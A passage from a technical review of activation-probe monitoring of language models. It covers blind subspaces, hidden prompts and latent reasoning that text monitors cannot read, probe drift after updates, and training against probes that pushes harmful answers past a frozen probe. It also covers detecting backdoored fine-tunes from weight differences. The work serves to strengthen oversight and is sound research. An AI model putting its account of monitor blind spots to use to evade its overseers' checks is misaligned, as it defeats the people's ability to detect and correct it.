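
The first theorem covers any deterministic φ and π. After t steps, the output determines the last t tokens of the window. After c steps it determines the whole window, because by then the window contains only tokens that the model has written. Suppose the window holds three tokens, the prompt was "a b c", and the model writes d, e and f. After one step the window is (b, c, d), and an observer who hasn't seen the prompt knows only d. After three steps it is (d, e, f), and the observer knows all of it. Past output therefore determines the present state, a property Kalman called constructibility. An observer who also knows the prompt knows the window from the start.

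The activations depend only on the context window and the weights, so anyone who has both can recompute them. Oldfield and colleagues therefore had to add a random vector to the residual stream to create a trace that wasn't in the text. This is of little help to users of a closed model, who don't have the weights. Anyone who does recompute the activations still has to interpret them, which is what probes are for.

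### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

The first theorem's conclusion fails if the window contains something the observer can't see, such as a system prompt, the standing instructions that many services put before the user's message. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, tested the simplest case. Liu and colleagues put one of 100 hidden tokens before a user's sentence and let the model write up to 100 tokens, always taking the most likely one. They then counted how many hidden tokens led to identical text. The largest group that did so contained about 35% of the hidden tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in Llama-2-7B. When they replaced the hidden token with an average of ten random token vectors, the shares were about 70% in GPT-2 and 15% in Llama-2-7B. The internal states still differed between hidden prompts, so the same text could come from many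 different computations.

These figures depend on what the user types. When Liu and colleagues optimized the user's prompt to reveal the hidden tokens, the largest group in GPT-2 shrank to about 1% of 1,000 hidden tokens. No choice of input would have helped in a linear system, so the active test benefits here from the model's nonlinearity. A single random token is also a very weak system prompt. Several paragraphs of instructions would probably change the output more, though an observer might still be unable to tell exactly what they said.

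The second theorem shows that some models that feed a vector of numbers back into the window, instead of a token, are neither observable nor constructible. The proof builds one whose state stays within a region where the visible output never changes. For example, suppose the state is a single number that shrinks by 10% at each step, and the model prints "A" whenever the number is below 1. Starting from 0.2 or 0.8 gives the same endless row of As. The result holds only if the observer sees less than the model feeds back, because an observer who saw the vectors could reconstruct the window as before. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't establish that any trained model behaves this way.

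*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) studies two designs with this kind of feedback, COCONUT and CODI, which insert several such vectors between the prompt and the answer in place of written reasoning. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that these vectors have no inherent meaning as text, so a monitor that reads text has nothing to read until the answer appears. Activation probes can still read the vectors. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee in which probes on the vectors of a deliberately backdoored model detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned.

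### Reading errors that confidence does not reveal

In ordinary transformers, activations contain all the information in the input text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different texts always produce different activations. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets those conditions, and the hard part is computing the text from the activations efficiently. A linear probe may still miss much of what the activations contain.

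In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael measured how well linear probes can read the model's error (loss) on each token. This is much narrower than observability in Kalman's sense.

A model's confidence predicts much of its loss, so Carmichael first removed that part with a regression that predicted each token's loss from the highest probability the model gave to any token and the activation's length. Carmichael then trained a linear probe to predict whether the actual loss was above or below the regression's prediction. The final measure is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two variables.

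In the smallest GPT-2, controlling for confidence and length lowered the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Also controlling for the entropy of the output probabilities lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and length removed 60% of the correlation on average, so a developer who skipped these controls would greatly overestimate what the probe adds.

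Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations and controlled for its predictions. About half of the remaining correlation survived in GPT-2 (0.140). The probe on a middle layer therefore used information that this network could not recover from the last layer.

This last control addresses a common misreading of probe results. A probe can be right when the model is wrong even if the output scores contain the same information, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) illustrates with a small example. Suppose a fact y is 0 or 1, and the model's scores for the answers "0" and "1" are 0 and y − 2. The first score is always higher, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong whenever y = 1. A probe can read y from the activations on every one of those errors, but y can also be read from the second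 score.

They then tested this on Pythia-1.4B, using a task where the model had to recall which item the prompt had paired with a name. When the fully trained model answered incorrectly, a decoder reading the final activation found the right answer 14% of the time, and one reading the scores found it 18% of the time. With only 193 errors and few training examples, the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage for the activations.

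### The same training, different readability

The Pythia models are well suited to comparing architectures because their developers trained them all on nearly the same data with the same kind of procedure. The table shows Carmichael's results for nine of them.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads | Correlation after controls | After also controlling for the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
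| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from data | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads all scored near 0.10, and the others ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the 1B model, which is in the higher group, is between two of the low-scoring models in size. Within the low-scoring models, no layer did much better than the other layers.

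Carmichael trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, in case the information was there in a form that a linear probe can't use. On new text, the correlation rose from 0.126 to 0.139 in the 410M model and from 0.129 to 0.172 in the 1.4B model. Nonlinear probes also raised it by 0.024 to 0.067 in models where the linear probe already worked. None of the low models reached 0.21, the bottom of the higher group in the table. However, the 1.4B model's 0.172 is almost the same as the 0.174 that a linear probe got on new text in Gemma 3 1B, which Carmichael counts as readable, so the two groups are less distinct than they appear in the table.

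At the first checkpoint, the signal was present in the 1.4B model, with a correlation of 0.297, close to the 1B model's 0.315. Both correlations fell below 0.15 about a ninth of the way through training. The 1B model recovered and finished at 0.246, while the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and finished at 0.106. The 1.4B model ended up better at predicting text, so ordinary measures of training progress would not have revealed that its signal had weakened. But the two models were also making different errors by then, and one model's remaining errors may have been harder to predict with a probe for reasons unrelated to how the model stores information.

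Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions, yet Carmichael measured 0.313 in the first and 0.093 in the second. Training evidently matters at least as much as architecture, so the study's title overstates architecture's role. Within Pythia, only one combination of layers and heads gave low values, so the results can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads.

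The practical effect is also small. Carmichael had the probe and a confidence-based monitor each flag 20% of GPT-2's tokens, and counted the half of the tokens with the highest loss as errors. The probe caught 14.9% of all errors that way without the other monitor also flagging them, while a random ranking in its place would have caught 13.0%. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the low models, the probe's share was 11.6%.

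A model with a low value can still be easy to monitor for misuse. Llama 3.1 8B has a low value, yet a linear probe on it distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.908 (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Developers therefore have to measure readability separately for each property that matters.

### When an update moves the signal

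A probe that works on one version of a model can fail on the next because its threshold no longer fits. If an update adds the same vector s to every activation, every score of a probe with weights w changes by w·s. The scores keep their order, so the developer only has to reset the threshold, as with the drifting false-alarm rates that Shire and Kim found.

The other kind of failure is a rotation. Suppose the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations is (2, 0, 0, 0), and an update changes it to (0, 0, 2, 0). A probe that reads only x1 can no longer separate the averages at any threshold, because the difference now lies in the probe's blind subspace.

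Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how often ordinary updates damage a frozen probe. Duan trained probes for four properties at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters.

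| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cases | None |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage varied by property. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests a model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain why the personal information probes degraded most.

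The information had usually survived the update. In 42 cases that Duan examined, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a way to repair the probe without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix A that maps the new activations to the old ones. The old probe, with weights w, is then applied to Ax instead of the new activation x. Since w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, this is the same as giving the probe new weights Aᵀw.

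The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the results were often much better than that. The personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The method requires the old model, and it can't make the probe read a direction that only the new model uses.

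Tsatsos found much less damage from much larger updates. He trained a probe on each of four base models to separate unsafe from safe prompts, then applied it to two successors of that model, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The average difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the same kind of prompts.

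If two classes form round clusters of equal size and the difference between their means rotates by an angle θ away from the probe, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation. For 30° this is 87%, which still allows a high AUROC. In the models trained on reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicts. One explanation is that part of the rotation lay in the probe's blind subspace.

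The two studies conflict less than they seem. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, including the unsafe counterparts to its harmless questions. Duan used the same set for the refusal probes, which were by far the most stable of the four. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan's figures include all six layers. A developer who wants to reuse a probe therefore can't rely on either result for a different property.

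Thresholds transfer less well than rankings, even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set each base model's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset.

The token position a probe reads may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their finished versions on a task about who wrote a text. Probes on the tokens of the text transferred with little loss. In both models tested with transplanted activations, the difference between versions came from the tokens after the text, from about the middle of the network onward. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, which could be one reason they went out of date. The result also complicates the advice to probe after the user's message, a position that David and colleagues found made probes more robust to typing errors.

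Reinforcement learning can gradually reduce a probe's accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed one open model through training on coding tasks, using a probe to identify which item the prompt had paired with a name. The accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoided about half of that loss, with accuracy falling only to 0.792.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports the most severe drift, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation corrected about half of the drift, and the rest required a correction that also stretched or mixed some directions. A monitor on a model still in training therefore needs scheduled recalibration.

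Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder because the two models share no coordinates. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) attempts this with unlabelled text and finds that the simplest probes, based on differences between averages, transfer best. Aligning the two models' activations more closely did not necessarily improve transfer.

### Training a model against its probes

Researchers have defeated fixed probes by optimizing inputs or models against them. A developer may also want to train a model against a probe, hoping that a model whose activations show fewer signs of harmfulness will behave better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests this on two models that readily answered harmful requests and one that often lied under pressure.

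Frozen probes made a poor training signal. Training lowered the probe scores as intended, but the models still gave harmful answers, with an average harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmful and harmless answers remained separable, but both groups had shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones across the probe's fixed boundary. The scores of harmless answers fell too, so a developer could track them as a possible warning sign.

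When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, the results were much better. Harmfulness dropped substantially, and the third model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe and to 0.75 with the best set of probes. But the models trained for harmlessness rarely refused outright, and often reinterpreted the request as something innocent or produced broken text.

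During training, the weights of the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° from where they started. As with the angles between probes and causal directions, this doesn't by itself prove that the original probe had stopped working. The shift in the frozen probe's scores is more direct evidence.

To test whether the models could still be monitored, the researchers trained new linear probes and recorded the AUROC at the best layer.

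| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against a linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against a set of nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Training against the probes evidently did not erase the distinction. On a harder honesty test, the AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so the main weakness on that test predated the training.

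The figures in the table come from a fixed set of labelled answers, not from answers the trained models wrote. They show that the models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text, but not that a probe would catch the models' own misbehaviour. New probes reached 0.88 and 0.90 on the two models trained against a frozen linear probe, even though the original probe had stopped flagging those models' harmful answers. A developer who reports only a new probe's accuracy could therefore miss that the probe in use has failed.

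## Choosing which directions to monitor

A developer who trains or replaces a probe also chooses which direction it reads. A few dozen probes will leave most directions unread whatever the developer chooses, so the developer has to start from what the monitor is supposed to catch.

### Goals that disagree

The Gramian W from the earlier sections gives several ways to score a set of probes. Its rank counts the independent directions that the readings cover. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, measures the total squared response over all directions. The logarithm of its determinant also measures response, but it falls sharply if any direction responds weakly. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, discuss all three as goals for placing actuators, and each has an exact counterpart for sensors. The previous sections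 added a fourth score, the largest change in behaviour that the monitor can miss.

The best probe to add can depend on which of these scores we use. To illustrate, we can start with the four-dimensional example with probes on x1 and x2 at both layers, and add one more first-layer probe with weights of length one.

| Added probe | Rank of W | Trace of W | Determinant of W | Largest hidden effect |
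|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4.25 | 0 | 5.7ε |
| x2 again | 3 | 5.25 | 0 | 4.9ε |
| x3 | 3 | 5.25 | 0 | 2.0ε |
| x4 | 4 | 5.25 | 0.5 | 5.7ε |

Choosing by rank or determinant would select x4, which has no effect on the behaviour x1 + 2·x3. The trace rises by 1 for every candidate because they all have the same length. Only choosing by the hidden effect would select x3. The second copy of x2 helps a little because the monitor infers x3 from a small difference between two x2 readings, and an extra reading makes that difference more reliable. A probe on the behaviour itself, scaled to length one, would give a hidden effect of 2.1ε, slightly worse than x3.

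The trace also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a probe's weights by 10 multiplies its contribution by 100 without revealing anything new, so a developer should first divide each reading by its ordinary variation. Even then, a strong response may have nothing to do with the task. *Multiscale Visibility Theory* (Akinci, 2026) describes a synthetic benchmark that combines a weak signal of interest at 260 Hz with a stronger, irrelevant signal at 380 Hz. Tuning the observer for maximum output energy selected 380 Hz, while tuning it for access to the signal of interest selected 260 Hz.

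Rank does not measure the strength of a response, which can vary enormously. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 90 brain regions in which an input to a single region could in principle control the whole network, but the energy required varied by orders of magnitude depending on the region.

For a known behaviour, then, the hidden effect is the right criterion for choosing directions. A developer who doesn't know which behaviour to worry about might fall back on the log-determinant, but this would use some probes on directions like x4.

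### Why the smallest sufficient set is hard to find

Suppose a developer wants to determine the whole state with as few sensors as possible, and each sensor can read only one variable. Under a fixed law of motion A, the eigenvectors of A are patterns of change that keep their shape at every step and only grow or shrink. If the sensors miss such a pattern at first, they will never detect it. A standard test in control theory shows that the sensors determine the whole state exactly when they respond to every eigenvector.

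If A has distinct eigenvalues, each eigenvector must therefore involve at least one measured variable. Suppose three eigenvectors involve the variables {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No single variable appears in all three sets, but any two variables include at least one from each. Finding the fewest variables that do this is the hitting set problem. It is easy for three sets, but no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

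That alone doesn't prove sensor selection is hard, because the eigenvectors of a matrix might only produce easy cases. *Minimal Controllability Problems* (Olshevsky, 2013) rules this out by showing how to convert any hitting set problem into a matrix whose smallest sufficient set of variables solves it. Sensor selection is therefore NP-hard, and so is finding a set within a factor of c·log n of the smallest, for some constant c, where n is the number of variables.

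A simple greedy method, which repeatedly adds the variable that raises the rank most, comes as close as this limit allows, up to a constant. Olshevsky found that on random networks of up to 100 variables, it never needed to add more than two, and one was enough in over 99% of cases, so the worst case may be rare in practice.

A transformer's layers differ, so the eigenvector test doesn't apply to it directly. But systems with identical layers are a special case of systems whose layers can differ, so no fast method can solve the general problem either. This doesn't establish how hard the problem is for any particular model.

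In the worst case, choosing the fewest sensors to monitor a single behaviour is much harder than choosing the fewest to monitor the whole state. Ballotta and colleagues review a theorem by Jadbabaie and colleagues about choosing the fewest actuators that can steer a system to one target state. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of (log n)^c of the smallest, for any constant c. Transposing the matrices turns this into the problem of choosing the fewest sensors whose readings determine one behaviour.

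A greedy search can select more probes than it needs, because two probes that are nearly useless on their own can be sufficient together. Suppose the behaviour is x1, and the available probes read x1 + 100·x2, x2 and x1 + 5·x3. The first two determine x1 exactly, but the third looks best on its own, so a greedy search would start with it and end up using all three.

All of this assumes a fixed list of sensors, such as single neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder, or probes that a company has already trained. A developer who can choose any weights for a sensor could read x1 directly.

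### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Greedy selection works well when the goal is *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a probe to a small set must help at least as much as adding the same probe to a larger set that contains the small one. If adding a probe also never lowers the score, greedy selection of k probes achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest improvement possible with k probes.

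To prove this, consider the gap between the current score and the best score possible with k probes. At any step, adding the entire best set would close this gap. By diminishing returns, one of its k probes must close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original, which is below 1/e. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better bound unless P = NP.

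Summers and colleagues proved that the rank and the log-determinant of the Gramian W are submodular. The trace is simpler because W is a sum of one matrix per sensor. Its trace is therefore a sum of separate contributions, and the best set of k sensors consists of those with the largest ones. But these contributions don't account for overlap between sensors, so a trace-based search would select sixteen near-copies of the same strong probe.

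These results also hold for systems whose dynamics change from step to step, as a network's do from layer to layer. *Multilinear Extensions in Submodular Optimization for Optimal Sensor Scheduling in Nonlinear Networks* (2024) extends them to a Gramian for nonlinear systems.

With 512 readings of a 4,096-dimensional activation, the determinant of W is always zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding αI to W makes the log-determinant finite, and is equivalent to assuming that a weak sensor already reads every direction. The adjusted score can rank candidate probes but, as noted earlier, it can't serve as a safety bound.

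Worst-case goals have no such guarantee. Suppose a state has two variables and the score is the smallest eigenvalue of W, which measures the response in the least visible direction. The first probe, on either variable, leaves the score at 0, and a second probe on the other variable raises it to 1, so returns increase. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) gives a less artificial example with three variables, in which the same actuator adds 0.001 to the score of a small set and 0.033 to the score of a larger one.

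The same thing happens with hidden effects. If e3 and e4 alter the behaviour of concern equally and neither is monitored, monitoring just one of them leaves the worst case unchanged. A greedy search, which adds one direction at a time, would therefore have no reason to choose either and might pick a useless direction instead.

Greedy selection can also fail when sensors differ in price. *Multi-type Sensor Placement for PDE-based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that the standard rule can then do arbitrarily badly because it ignores price. Suppose a budget of 10 buys either one sensor that improves the score by 11 or ten sensors that improve it by 10 each. The rule picks the first and gains 11 instead of 100. Designers of monitors face a similar choice between a linear probe and a method that takes more compute because it makes the model process extra text.

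Developers should calculate where to place monitors rather than rely on intuition. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies where to put tamper-proof counters in a mobile network so that they cover the quantities that matter for safety. On one ring-shaped network, two adjacent counters did better than two spread apart. Greedy selection found the optimum in all five configurations tested, each of which needed only two counters. The earlier argument for probing two layers that are far apart is only a starting point, and a developer should check it against the Gramian.

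### The best directions to add

If the developer can choose any directions, the worst-case problem has an exact and easy solution. Dahlem and Vieira prove this for a monitor M and a part V of the model, such as the value matrices of an attention layer. They measure danger by the residual gain, which is the largest effect on V per unit of change within the blind subspace.

Let the columns of N be perpendicular unit vectors that span the blind subspace. The matrix VN then describes how V responds to unseen changes. Call its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The residual gain starts at σ₁. If the developer may add q directions from the blind subspace to the monitor, the theorem states that

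smallest possible residual gain = σ_{q+1}

and that the q strongest singular directions of VN achieve it.

Monitoring these directions limits the gain of an unseen change to σ_{q+1}, because any such change is a combination of the weaker directions. No other choice of q directions does better. Monitoring any q directions imposes q linear equations on an unseen change, and some nonzero combination of the q + 1 strongest directions must satisfy them all. That combination stays unseen, and its gain is at least σ_{q+1} because every direction in it is at least that strong.

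In the four-dimensional example with first-layer probes only, the behaviour responds to the unseen directions e3 and e4 with strengths 2 and 0, so monitoring e3 lowers the residual gain from 2 to 0. In general, the number of directions that must be added to bring the residual gain to zero equals the increase in rank from appending the rows of V to M. Here the rank rises from 2 to 3, so one direction is enough.

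Greedy selection finds a best set of directions in this setting, because the best q + 1 directions always include a best set of q. Sensor placement was hard in the results on that problem because the sensors had to be chosen from a fixed list.

The theorem holds for any linear map, so V could also be the gradient of a behaviour or the Jacobian of the model's output. A developer could similarly restrict the operator K to the blind subspace and monitor its strongest eigenvectors. Nobody appears to have published this for a set of probes. The method would have K's weaknesses, especially that K changes with the prompt and gives little weight to rare outputs.

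### How many directions real models need

Dahlem and Vieira calculated these budgets for every layer and query head of eight models. Each starting monitor reads one head's queries and keys, and V is the value map of the whole layer. The table gives the median number of added directions needed to cut the residual gain tenfold.

| Model | Unread directions | Needed for a tenfold cut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
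| GPT-2 | 640 | 533 | 83% |
| SmolLM2 | 1,920 | 1,518 | 79% |
| Qwen-0.5B | 768 | 128 | 17% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,280 | 256 | 20% |
| Qwen-3B | 1,792 | 256 | 14% |
| Qwen-7B | 3,328 | 512 | 15% |
| Llama-1B | 1,920 | 512 | 27% |
| Llama-3B | 2,816 | 1,024 | 36% |

GPT-2 and SmolLM2 give every attention head its own value matrix, and together these matrices respond to nearly every direction with comparable strength. In one GPT-2 head, monitoring 160 more well-chosen directions lowered the gain only from 6.1 to 1.8. In most GPT-2 heads, the weakest direction's gain is more than a hundredth of the strongest's, so cutting the gain a hundredfold would require monitoring all 640 directions.

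The Qwen and Llama models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Their value maps therefore have fewer rows. Qwen-0.5B's have 128, so each responds to at most that many independent directions. Monitoring those directions closes the gap completely. Reducing the gap tenfold required monitoring almost as many directions, because the nonzero singular values all stay fairly large.

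These budgets are still far larger than the handful of probes in a typical monitor, and they cover only what the value map reads in one layer. The feed-forward network reads the same activation, and its first matrix usually has more rows than the activation has dimensions, so exact coverage of what it reads would probably require monitoring every direction.

The choice of directions matters more than their number. Dahlem and Vieira compared three monitors on Qwen2.5-0.5B, each reading 224 directions, a quarter of the model's 896 dimensions. The first read the directions to which the value map responds most strongly, and left no residual gain. The second read a head's queries and keys plus the best additional directions. It left 43% of the original gain, because the queries and keys used up 128 of its 224 directions. The third read random directions and left 89%, and it still left 60% when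 it read three quarters of the dimensions.

The random result is close to 87% (√0.75), the value that the earlier calculation for random adapters gives when three quarters of the dimensions are unread. Random monitors improve slowly because the unread part of the worst direction shrinks only as the number of unread dimensions falls.

Dahlem and Vieira also tried reading the directions in which ordinary activations vary most. This left the largest residual, so principal components of ordinary traffic are a poor guide to what a layer uses. Adapters confined to a monitor's directions learned their task almost equally well whichever directions the monitor read, so task performance can't reveal a badly chosen monitor.

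### Directions from weight differences

A defender who receives a fine-tuned model may care more about what the fine-tuning writes than about what a layer reads, which is what the value map shows. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, get directions from the weights without labelled examples. For the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, they subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keep the 20 strongest output directions of each difference. This gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model, or 1,160 without the last three layers, which they left out for numerical stability.

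The monitor records the cosine between each direction and the activation at every token of ordinary conversations, and stores the lowest and highest values for each direction. It raises an alarm if any cosine in a later conversation falls outside the range for its direction.

The monitor was tested on 13 models with backdoors that switched off refusals when a trigger appeared. It flagged between 44% and 100% of the triggered conversations on first encounter, and at most 1.2% of ordinary ones. It caught at least 99% in each of the five models whose backdoors came from poisoned reinforcement learning. The lowest rate, 44%, was for a fully fine-tuned model whose trigger was two separate words.

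The method generally worked better on LoRA adapters than on full fine-tuning, and rank may be part of the reason. Twenty directions per matrix are enough to cover every direction a rank-8 adapter can write to, whereas full fine-tuning can change thousands.

In one of the poisoned models, Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for the trigger in the principal components of the activations. On real conversations, these components did not separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones, even after they added 100 triggered prompts to 1,000 ordinary ones. A single direction from the weight difference separated them reasonably well on the same data. The backdoor accounted for much of the change in the weights but little of the overall variation in activations.

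In Kalman's terms, these directions describe what the fine-tuning can reach, and the singular directions of the value map describe what affects the next computation. A change can cause harm through that layer only if the fine-tuning can reach it and it affects the next computation, so a developer might prioritize directions that score highly on both. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a monitor.

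The method requires the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and no better than chance for another. They acknowledge that the method isn't robust against a publisher who knows about it.

### How varied the training data must be

Most developers choose directions by training a probe on whatever examples they have. A probe trained on one kind of conversation may miss the same danger in another kind. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how serious this problem is for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

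Checkervarty trained probes, mainly on Gemma-3-27B, using between 10 and 590 conversations written by language models. He summarized each learning curve by its half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half of the eventual improvement in AUROC. The median half-gain size was 22 examples for the high-stakes and harm probes but 164 for the instruction probes.

The instruction probes generalized less well from one kind of conversation to another. (One kind involved unjustified refusals, for example, and another involved answers that ignored a newly supplied document.) Probes trained on one kind and tested on the others had an AUROC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. With real conversations, the figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Learning a single kind was not much harder for the instruction probes. When the training examples matched the kind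 being tested, the half-gain size was about 11 for instructions and 7 for the other two properties.

Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning a training set. If a property covers K kinds of conversation and T is the AUROC on kinds the probe hasn't seen, a mixed training set needs about

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of just the right kind. With perfect transfer the factor is 1, and with transfer no better than chance (T = 0.5) it is K. For six kinds and the 0.59 measured on real instruction data, the rule gives 5.1, and the measured factor was 4.7. It was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real data, but on only 8 of 13 with generated data.

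The angles between directions would not have predicted how well the probes transferred. For all three properties, the directions that separated the classes in different kinds of conversation were about equally close to perpendicular, yet the probes transferred well for one property and poorly for another. A developer therefore has to test transfer directly.

Adding more training examples also can't make up for unrealistic ones. Probes trained on generated conversations levelled off at an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, while those trained on real conversations of the right kind reached 0.99 or more. The study covers only three properties and one type of linear probe, so the exact numbers may not apply to other monitors.

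### False alarms as probes are added

When a probe trained on one kind of conversation doesn't work on another, training a separate probe for each kind increases false alarms. They add up across probes, as they did across the grouped runs in Gao's tests. If each probe independently flags 1% of harmless conversations, 16 probes together flag 15%, and 512 (16 at each of 32 layers) flag 99%.

To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, each of the 512 probes can flag only about one harmless conversation in 51,000. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 2.3 standard deviations for one probe to 4.1. Real probes usually overlap, so the total is lower than this calculation suggests. Measuring such a low rate for each probe also takes many harmless conversations.

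Zhong and Raghunathan bound the false alarm rate without assuming a normal distribution or independent probes. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the bound is 4%. Their measured rates were lower, probably in part because related directions tend to leave their normal ranges on the same conversations.

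A developer could instead use one alarm for the total size of all the readings, as the formula for the largest hidden effect assumes. This combined alarm is better than separate alarms at detecting a change spread across many readings, but worse at detecting a change in only one. With 512 independent readings and the same 1% limit, a change to a single reading must be about 8.8 standard deviations to have an even chance of triggering the combined alarm, compared with 4.1 for separate alarms. If every reading changes by 0.39 standard deviations, the combined alarm again has an even chance of detecting it, while separate alarms have only about a 5% chance.

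Adding a useless probe makes the combined alarm worse because the extra reading raises the threshold needed to keep the same false-alarm rate. In the four-dimensional example, if each reading varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary use, a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold ε of 3.6 for four readings and 3.9 for five. Adding the probe on x4 leaves the hidden effect at 5.7ε, so the larger ε raises it from 20.8 to 22.1. Adding the probe on x3 raises ε by the same amount but still lowers the hidden effect to 7.8.

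Sending alarms to a second, more resource-intensive check lets a developer tolerate more of them, but the gain in sensitivity is small. With 512 separate probes, raising the permitted total alarm rate from 1% to 5% lowers each threshold only from 4.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Keeping the limit at 1% and using only the 16 most useful probes lowers it to 3.2.

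## Covering what the chosen probes leave out

Most directions stay unread however carefully a developer chooses probes, and each extra probe requires raising the thresholds on the others. An anomaly detector instead learns what activations look like in ordinary conversations and raises an alarm at anything else, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which directions matter.

### Scoring unusual activations

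The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average ordinary activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. D measures the size of a change in units of standard deviation, so a small change can make D large in a direction where ordinary activations hardly vary.

A second score keeps the main principal components of ordinary activations as the columns of a matrix U and measures the energy outside them:

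|(I − UUᵀ)(x − μ)|²

A third approach trains an autoencoder on ordinary activations and uses its reconstruction error, |x − x̂|², as the score. This score can change even when every feature value stays the same, as when x2 rises in the earlier two-feature dictionary.

The four-dimensional example shows how the first two scores differ. Suppose x1, x2 and x4 vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary text, and x3 equals x2 plus independent noise of 0.1. U keeps three components and leaves out a fourth, which is almost exactly the difference between x3 and x2. The changes in the table start from the average activation.

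| Change | Change in first-layer readings | Change in behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Energy outside U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 rises by 1 | None | 2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| x2 and x3 both rise by 1 | x2 rises by 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.00 |
| x4 rises by 10 | None | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |

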